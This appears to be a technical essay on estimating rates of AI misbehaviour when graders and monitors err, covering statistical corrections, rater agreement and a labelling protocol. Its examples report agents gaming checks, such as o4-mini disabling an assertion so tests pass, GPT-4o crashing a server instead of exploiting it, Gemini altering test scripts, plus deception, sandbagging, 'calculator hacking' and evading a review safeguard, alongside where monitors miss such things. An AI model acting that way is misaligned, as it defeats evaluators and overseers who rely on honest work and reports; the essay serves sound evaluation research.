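Developers often use these rates to show that a new model behaves better than an old one. If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the reported gap between them equals the true gap multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. For the grader in the table, J is 0.80. True rates of 1% and 4% are reported as 5.8% and 8.2%, so the gap shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4. The ratio between the rates shrinks much more, from 4 to about 1.4.

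The two models are still ranked correctly in that example, but the order can change if the grader makes different mistakes on different models. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of runs and writes long, rambling transcripts, so the grader wrongly flags 5% of its runs without misbehavior. The other misbehaves in 4% of runs but writes tidy transcripts, and the grader wrongly flags only 2% of such runs. If the grader's sensitivity is 85% for both, the reported rates are 6.6% and 5.3%, so the model that misbehaves more often has the lower reported rate. If both models misbehaved in 2% of runs, the reported rates would be 6.6% and 3.7%, and the difference would come entirely from the grader's errors.

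Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this in real data. Two model graders judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered biology questions correctly, and Fiedler compared the verdicts with the known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the graders' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with 95% intervals well away from zero. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). The graders judged correctness rather than misbehaviour, but the same formula applies.

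Comparing flag rates can also mislead when the monitor is more sensitive to one model's misbehaviour than another's, especially if most flags are correct. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra drew about half as many high-severity misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulated deployment of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Gonzales (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI acknowledges Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, it would produce half as many correct flags for Astra even if the two models misbehaved equally often.

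No published evidence shows that sensitivity fell that far. Futurum Group also reports that the rate of attempts to get around an automatic review safeguard was zero for Astra and 5% for Sol. Such an attempt is an action, so it should be visible in the tool calls whatever the model writes in its reasoning. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the halving of flags is a poor measure of its size. In an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

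### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the grader's error rates can run the formula backwards. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which face the same problem with rare diseases:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

For a reported rate of 6.6%, this gives (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 2%, the true rate.

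The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If an evaluator assumes a specificity of 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate is about 0.8%. At 96% it is 3.2%, and at 93% the formula gives a negative number. An error in the sensitivity changes the result much less at this base rate, and using 75% instead of 85% gives 2.3%.

To estimate a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people would have to review about 1,800 benign transcripts (1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.01²). MALT has 1,014 human-reviewed benign runs, which would give a margin of about ±1.3 points. Many of those runs are attempts at the same tasks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

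The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate in use as in the test set. METR warns that the prompted misbehaviour in MALT is often obvious and that agents may be capable of subtler strategies. If the true rate of hacks were 2% and the grader caught only 50% of them in use, an evaluator who assumed it caught 85% would get a corrected rate of 1.1%.

Measuring a grader's error rates on one model and applying them to others saves labelling, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. When Fiedler did this for the biology questions, the correction made the reversal worse. Gemma appeared to be 33.0 or 21.8 points less accurate than Qwen, when it was actually 4.8 points more accurate. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but the intervals were too wide to use. On mathematics questions, where the two models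 were almost equally accurate, the shared correction roughly doubled one grader's error, although there was no clear sign that either grader treated the models differently.

### How wide should the interval be?

An interval around a corrected rate has to include uncertainty about the grader as well as about the sample. Lee and colleagues build theirs from this approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \hat\pi^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

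Here $n$ is the number of transcripts that only the grader has labelled. People have also labelled a calibration set of $m_0$ innocent and $m_1$ guilty transcripts. Grading more transcripts is easy, but it shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only if people label more transcripts. All three terms are larger when the grader is poor, because they are divided by J².

Suppose the grader from the table labels 10,000 transcripts and flags 6.6% of them. If the calibration set has 100 guilty and 200 innocent transcripts, the 95% interval for the true rate is 0 to 5.3%, including Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments. With 1,800 innocent transcripts instead of 200, the interval narrows to 0.6% to 3.4%. An evaluator who ignored the grader's errors would report a much narrower interval, about 6.1% to 7.1%, that does not contain the true rate.

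In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel, while their corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The corrected intervals contained the true win rates at least 95% of the time for all six models, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide can separate a very good chatbot from a poor one but would be useless for measuring a behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs.

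When a behaviour is rare, most of the calibration set should be transcripts that don't contain it. Lee and colleagues suggest a rule for dividing the set, which in this example gives about eight transcripts without the behaviour for each one with it. But their rule assumes a nearly perfect grader, and minimising the variance directly gives a ratio of about 30 to 1.

### Prediction-powered inference

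The main alternative is prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of transcripts that the grader has also labelled. The evaluator works out how far the grader's rate was from the human rate in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the grader's rate for everything else. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\pi = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

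$\bar{Y}$ is the rate based on human labels in the sample, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the grader's rates in the remaining transcripts and in the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the grader's labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that the original method has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They also showed that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be under their assumptions. Their formulas can be applied to the running example, which has a true rate of 2%, 10,000 transcripts labelled only by the grader, and 1,900 random transcripts also labelled by people.

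| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.39 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±1.12 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.63 |
| PPI++, best weight | ±0.57 |

In the third row, an evaluator who has paid people to read 1,900 random transcripts would do better to ignore the automatic grader than to correct it with either of the first two methods. Even PPI++ gains little, and its best weight on the grader's labels is only about 0.2. Lee and colleagues found the same limit for the Rogan-Gladen correction. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their condition implies that both must exceed about 98% for the corrected grader to beat human labels alone at a base rate of 2%, but only about 85% near a base rate of 50%.

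A grader is more useful for deciding what people should read. In a set of 10,000 transcripts with a true rate of 2%, the grader would flag 660. People could read all of those to remove every false flag, then spend the other 1,240 readings on random unflagged transcripts to estimate how many hacks the grader missed. The margin then falls to roughly ±0.4 points, though that figure is itself uncertain because only about four missed hacks would turn up among the 1,240. For very rare failures, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest a related approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which is to oversample the conversations where failure is likely and then correct for the oversampling.

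The choice between Rogan-Gladen and prediction-powered inference depends mostly on where the human labels came from. Prediction-powered inference requires human labels on a random sample of the transcripts being studied. Evaluators often have instead a collection built to test graders, with many examples of misbehaviour. In MALT, 62% of the reviewed runs contain some labelled behaviour, and METR warns against treating the dataset's label frequencies as base rates.

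The original prediction-powered method would give a badly wrong estimate if it used a collection with that mixture. At a base rate of 62%, the grader from the table understates the rate by about 7.5 points, so the method would add 7.5 points to the reported 6.6% and estimate that 14% of runs contained a hack. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still recover 2%, because it uses only the error rates, which can stay the same when the base rate changes. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. PPI++ is generally the better choice when evaluators can label a random sample of each model's transcripts, and Fiedler found that it performed best of the methods he compared. On the biology questions, however, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

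### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human label as correct. If it isn't, the correction makes the grader's rate match the rate the person would have reported, including the person's mistakes.

If the person misses 5 of the 20 hacks in 1,000 transcripts and wrongly flags no other runs, an evaluator using their labels would correct the grader's 6.6% to 1.5%, which is the person's own rate. Someone else who catches 85% of hacks but wrongly flags 1% of the other runs would report 2.7%, so the corrected rate would also be 2.7%. More labels from the same person would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. Hayward and Hofer made a similar argument about preventable hospital deaths.

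The grader may be more accurate than the human raters. The GPT-5 system card reports that people agreed with OpenAI's factuality grader on 75% of claims. When staff inspected the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. Correcting the grader to match the people would therefore have made the reported error rate too low. The inspection is reassuring about the grader, but the inspectors were also making judgements and may have been persuaded by its explanations.

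Latent-class models try to estimate the base rate and the graders' error rates without any reference label. They treat the truth as an unobserved category and find the rates that best explain how often each combination of labels occurs. For example, if three graders have the error rates from the table and make independent mistakes, then at a base rate of 2% all three would flag the same transcript about 12 times in 1,000. If their labels were unrelated, this would happen less than once in 1,000. The excess shows that the graders are detecting something real, and the frequencies of the other combinations show how often each grader misses it.

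Two raters labeling one group of transcripts don't provide enough data to estimate the model's five unknowns, which are the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. Their yes-or-no labels can combine in four ways, and because the four frequencies must add up to 100%, only three are independent. Three raters give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns, which is just enough if the raters are better than chance. Two raters can also be enough if they label two groups of transcripts with different base rates and have the same error rates in both.

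Ratings from three raters on one group are only enough to fit the statistical model, so they can't also test its assumption that the raters' mistakes are independent. That assumption is a bad one for AI graders, which often make the same mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues found. If three graders all mistake the same lucky scores for hacks, the statistical model will count those runs as hacks. If they all miss the same subtle sandbagging, it will count those runs as clean and overestimate every grader's sensitivity.

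A latent-class model can therefore estimate the mistakes that raters make separately, but not the ones they share. It also can't show that the category it finds matches the evaluator's definition of reward hacking. Adding a person to a panel of AI raters helps if the person makes different mistakes. To relax the assumption that raters' mistakes are independent, researchers need more raters or outside information, such as runs whose true label they know because they planted the shortcut.

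### Why kappa doesn't give the bias

Evaluators who validate a grader often publish a kappa between the grader and a person. Even if the person is always right, kappa does not give the size of the bias in the reported rate, or its direction. Here are three graders that label the same 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a hack:

| Grader | Hacks caught | False flags | Reported rate | Kappa with the truth |
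|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7 | 1 | 0.8% | 0.49 |
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 2.0% | 0.49 |
| Suspicious | 18 | 33 | 5.1% | 0.49 |

All three graders have the same kappa, but one reports less than half the true rate and another reports two and a half times it. Kappa doesn't show this bias because it combines missed hacks and false flags into one number, and the bias depends on the difference between them. The balanced grader reports the true rate because its ten false flags offset the ten hacks it missed, but half of the transcripts it flags contain no hack.

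Kappa between two graders, like those compared in *Incident-Arena*, is even less informative, because neither grader's labels are the ground truth. To correct a rate, an evaluator needs the sensitivity and specificity, or the full table of joint labels to calculate them from.

### Rates published with a grader's errors

Few evaluators seem to publish these figures. Fiedler says it is common to report raw grader output with no correction or uncertainty interval. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are at an early stage.

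The *GPT-5 System Card* from August 2025 is a useful exception because it reports its monitor's estimated accuracy along with the rates. The monitor read the models' reasoning in a representative set of conversations and flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses by the older model o3 and 2.1% by GPT-5 Thinking. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its sensitivity at 84%.

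The true rate is the reported rate times precision, divided by sensitivity. This gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5 if the monitor's precision and sensitivity on OpenAI's internal set also held in ordinary use. But precision depends on the share of conversations that are deceptive, and OpenAI doesn't give that share for the internal set. If it was half, the two figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. The false-positive rate in ordinary use must have been much lower, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in total. So either no more than about 10% of the internal set was deceptive, or its non-deceptive conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

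The false-positive rate in ordinary use could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to about 2.1%. This puts GPT-5's true deception rate between 0% and 2.5%, and o3's between 3.3% and 5.7%. OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5 deceives less often holds across the whole range if the monitor works about equally well on both models, though the size of the improvement is much less certain. Even with no false flags, the monitor's sensitivity on GPT-5 would have to be as low as 37% for the two models to be equally deceptive.

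Rates published in 2026 are often far lower, which makes them more sensitive to false flags. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations in every 100,000 outputs. A false-positive rate of 0.05% could account for all of them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later used graders to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. "Calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, occurred in 35 of every 100,000 turns. To show that false flags alone could not produce that figure, people would need to check about 8,500 innocent turns and find that the grader had flagged none of them.

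Williams and colleagues say that their graders have been validated but may be imperfect. Their main result is that rates in simulated conversations predicted the rates after release quite well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is good evidence that the rates are reproducible but weaker evidence that they are right, because the same graders labelled both sets of conversations. A grader that regularly mistakes a certain kind of innocent reply for deception would do so in both.

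If evaluators know the sensitivity, they can set an upper limit on the true rate without knowing the false-positive rate. Apart from sampling error, the true rate can't exceed the reported rate divided by the sensitivity. For example, if OpenAI's graders catch at least half of all harassment, 47 flags per 100,000 means at most 94 real violations per 100,000. For behaviour that is dangerous even when rare, this limit may matter more than the exact rate.

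Measuring a grader's sensitivity is hard because somebody has to find the cases it missed. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is useful evidence, but employees mostly report what they notice, and a monitor could catch all of those cases while missing many less noticeable ones. When METR used other methods to search for reward hacking, it found a few obvious hacks that its monitors had missed.

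## What makes raters agree more, and are the labels then better?

Raters tend to agree more when categories are few and distinct, when written rules settle borderline cases, and when several people vote on each label. Training probably helps too, though the HFACS evidence for it is weaker than it looks. But raters can agree more without labelling more accurately, and some of these methods raise agreement partly because raters no longer have to answer the hard question.

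### Training and practice

In their review of HFACS studies, Cohen and colleagues concluded that reliability was generally highest when raters had training, coded many causal factors and used the system without major changes. They inferred this by comparing studies that differed in many other ways. Li and Harris's trained pair agreed far better than Olsen's self-taught raters, for example, but the two studies also differed in the number of raters and the kind of incident. In the later thesis, Cohen calls many of these conclusions "speculative" because the papers gave little detail about how the raters had worked.

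The conclusion about numbers is the weakest. Coding more factors makes a coefficient more precise, but it raises agreement only if the raters learn as they go. Cohen's three hospital raters provide a rough test. After two days of HFACS training and some joint practice, they reached a kappa of 0.635 on 878 events from one hospital. They then had a brief refresher, but no joint practice, and reached 0.642 on 4,233 events from a second hospital. The training seems to have carried over, but agreement barely rose even though the raters coded nearly five times as many events. They may have improved slightly more than this, because the first set included the 150 events they had practised on.

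A proper experiment would give extra practice to a randomly chosen half of a class and compare the two halves. Ergai proposed a standard HFACS training programme but left it for future work. Any gains from training may also wear off, as they seem to have done for Cotter and Yesilbas's pilots.

### Clearer categories and rules

The evidence about the number of categories is firmer, because Ergai's raters coded the same statements at two levels of detail and agreed better on the four tiers than on the 19 categories. Agreement also seems to depend on how distinct the categories are. Within the supervision tier, alpha was 0.82 for failure to correct a known problem, but 0.51 for inadequate supervision and 0.49 for planned inappropriate operations. To identify failure to correct a known problem, a rater can look for a sign that the supervisor knew about it, whereas almost any failing by a manager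 could count as inadequate supervision.

Rules and examples can make the boundary between categories clearer, but borderline cases may remain. *An AI-powered research assistant in the lab*, a guide to classifying text with language models, advises researchers to measure agreement separately for each category. The raters then discuss whether a description was ambiguous or a boundary unclear, and the researchers rewrite the definition or add a rule. They repeat this until agreement is acceptable. If they keep testing on the same cases, though, the final agreement figure will be too high because the raters will have learned the answers to those cases.

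*The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* avoided this problem. The tool classifies how people respond when a colleague raises a safety concern. After several rounds of revision, three research assistants applied the final version to 110 flight-deck transcripts that they had not used before, and reached an alpha of 0.77. However, they had taken part in the revisions and kept meeting one of the researchers to discuss difficult cases, so new raters with only the written rules might agree less.

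Ey and colleagues added 50 agreed examples between their two pilots, and kappa rose on five of six measures. Because they also replaced one of the two reviewers, the examples may not have caused the increase.

### How CAISI improved its graders

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, described in late 2025 how it had built a system of model graders to find cheating in its transcripts. One of the most useful changes was giving the graders each task's intended solution. In hacking challenges, where designers hide a secret string in many different places, the graders had been mistaking legitimate solutions for cheating. They became much more reliable once they had the official write-ups.

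A software task from CAISI's logs shows why this helps. OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion, a check built into the code, fail when some keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. The agent disabled the assertion instead, and its submission passed the tests. A grader that knows the suggested fix can see at once that the agent didn't make it. But the grader may also treat every departure from the official solution as cheating. CAISI deliberately used such strict graders in the early stages to miss less cheating, then had people review the flags and refine the instructions.

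CAISI also rewrote unclear task rules. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack a server through a known software vulnerability, the old instructions forbade looking up further details on the internet. CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions allow this but forbid looking up analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made attack code. Clearer instructions like these reduced false positives.

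CAISI looked for unclear rules by having several models grade the same transcripts and reviewing the cases where they disagreed. It gave the graders examples of what to flag and what not to flag on each benchmark. It also kept several graders in the final system, because their combined score shows degrees of confidence and reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes.

These practices are sensible, but CAISI gives no before-and-after figures, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. Also, if all the graders misread a rule in the same way, they will agree with each other, and looking for disagreements won't uncover the mistake.

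### Discussion and majority votes

Cohen's three hospital raters all chose the same category for about two-thirds of the first hospital's events, and at least two of them agreed on 94%. They then discussed 55 events that had no majority category, agreed on a category for 46 and set the other nine aside as uncodable.

The 94% reflects a looser standard than unanimity, not more reliable raters. With three raters and only two labels, there is always a majority, even if everyone guesses. Agreement after discussion is looser still, since one confident rater can win over the others. The choice of standard hardly affected the main result here, because the mix of categories was similar whether Cohen counted unanimous, majority or discussed labels.

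Discussion works best after raters have labelled the same cases independently. Bowditch and colleagues held weekly meetings, but these could not catch errors that a rater was confident about, because nobody else had coded the report and the rater had no reason to bring it up.

A majority vote can make a grader look more reliable than the experts who check it. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of AI agents that each had half the information needed to solve a puzzle. A model grader answered four yes-or-no questions about each dialogue. One was whether every claim was grounded, meaning traceable to something either agent had been given. In one failure, an agent listed walls that were not on its map, apparently because it had swapped rows and columns. Four experts answered the same questions for 100 dialogues without seeing the grader's labels.

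| Question | Experts with one another | Grader with expert majority | A fifth expert with the majority (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were all claims grounded? | 0.398 | 0.707 | 0.52 |
| Did an agent ask for specific facts? | 0.650 | 0.668 | 0.76 |
| Did they combine their information? | 0.694 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| Did the receiving agent recheck the answer? | 0.567 | 0.508 | 0.69 |

All the figures are kappas. On grounding, the grader matched the majority of the experts far better than the experts matched one another. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the vote, which cancels out differences in how strict each expert was. The effect can be estimated by supposing that half the dialogues are grounded and that each expert is right with probability $q$, making mistakes independently. The kappa between two experts is then

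$$\kappa = (2q - 1)^2$$

A kappa of 0.398 means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. The majority of four such experts, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right about 91% of the time, because experts who make mistakes independently seldom form a wrong majority. A rater compared with the majority is therefore measured against a more accurate reference than a single expert.

The last column shows how well another expert of the same quality would match the majority. For grounding, using the majority vote accounts for a rise in agreement from 0.40 to about 0.52, and the rest of the rise suggests that the grader was better than a typical expert at this question. On the other three questions, the grader did worse than a fifth expert would. These estimates assume that the experts' mistakes are independent, and the dialogues were puzzles rather than cases of misbehaviour. But they show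 that it is fair to compare the grader with an expert only if that expert is also measured against the majority of the others.

### Agreement on the wrong label

Voting removes mistakes that raters make separately, but not the ones they share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer agreed with the reference label 90.9% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, it would have agreed about 99.99% of the time. The best single model did at least as well as the panel on all of the paper's three data sets, and on one it scored 84.2% to the panel's 77.7%. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the models' "mistakes" may be defensible.

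Adding different kinds of grader helps only if they are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker open ones, which made different mistakes. This doubled the effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three of the frontier models on their own reached 93.3%.

Raters can also agree because a rule dictates the answer. Prasad and colleagues' graders agreed that shortcuts nobody had forbidden were hacks partly because their instructions defined them that way. Transluce's rule that anything unknown is not severe should also make labels more consistent, but it pushes every doubtful case toward "not severe".

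CAISI's new rules are easier to defend because the agents see them too. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o once "solved" a task by flooding the server with random data until it stopped responding, without using the vulnerability. The old instructions did not require agents to use it. The new ones do, and they state that an attempt like GPT-4o's will count as a failure. An agent that floods the server now is breaking a stated rule, but calling the earlier run a violation would apply that rule retroactively.

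Merging categories is the surest way to raise percent agreement, since raters who agreed before still agree and some who disagreed now agree too. This does no harm when an evaluator wants only an overall hacking rate and merges the kinds of shortcut that Jiang and colleagues' raters confused. But a safety office that merged skill-based errors with decision errors would no longer know which remedy its staff needed. If an AI evaluator merged reward hacking with honest error and called both "failed runs", raters would agree almost perfectly, but the evaluator could no longer measure the cheating rate. Shappell's proposal to reduce the number of nanocodes from 147 is safest where two codes would lead to the same remedy.

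### Checks that don't depend on raters

Running an agent's work again can give some evidence about whether a label is right. Gabor and colleagues hid some of the tests for their programming problems. A solution that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one would look like a hack. On the 145 problems with sound tests, three agents produced a total of five hacks. Two passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two others failed the visible tests, so they did not fit the pattern. In the fifth, Gemini altered the test script, but its solution was correct and passed all the tests.

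The hidden tests also flagged four honest solutions, each of which failed only one test. This can happen when a program is too slow or misses an unusual case. Another automatic check, for edits to the test files, flagged six runs in which Gemini deleted the test script. All six solutions were correct, and Gemini seems to have been tidying up. A person still had to interpret these flags.

Planted shortcuts, like those of Prasad and colleagues, give researchers more control, but they test only for the kinds of hack someone thought to plant. A drop in the held-out score shows that a solution doesn't work elsewhere, but not whether the agent knew that. For sandbagging and deceit, there may be nothing to rerun as a check.

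These checks are most useful for testing the raters. Evaluators can mix runs with known shortcuts into a labelling study to find mistakes that all the raters share, at least for that kind of shortcut.

### A protocol for a labelling study

A study of reward hacking could proceed as follows:

1. Practise on transcripts that won't count towards the result. Rewrite the rules where raters disagree, then fix them before the real labelling begins. Record which of the rules the agents had seen.

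2. Draw a random sample from all the transcripts, including those that the grader cleared. Add extra transcripts from each of the grader's categories and some close to its threshold, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint guide by CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators, recommends. Keep a record of each transcript's chance of selection, so that the extra ones don't distort the rate.

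3. Have two people label every transcript independently, at least one of whom had no part in writing the rules. A third person then labels the disagreements without seeing the first two labels. The third should also label a random selection of the transcripts on which the first two agreed, mixed in with the rest, which may expose some shared mistakes.

4. Hide the agent's name, the grader's label and the other raters' labels. The score is more difficult, because raters may need it to recognise a hack, but knowing the outcome can also sway them, as it did Caplan's anaesthesiologists. Raters can label each transcript once without the score and again with it, and the study can keep both answers.

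5. Publish the table of the first two raters' labels from before any discussion, and a second table that compares the grader's labels with the final ones. Calculate intervals from the number of transcripts, not the number of votes. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons became statistically significant only because of that choice.

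6. Let raters answer "cannot tell", and keep those cases in the tables. Report the rate twice, once counting the unclear cases as hacks and once counting them as clean. If a random sample of 1,000 transcripts contains 20 hacks and 15 unclear cases, the reported rate is 2.0% to 3.5%, before any allowance for sampling error.
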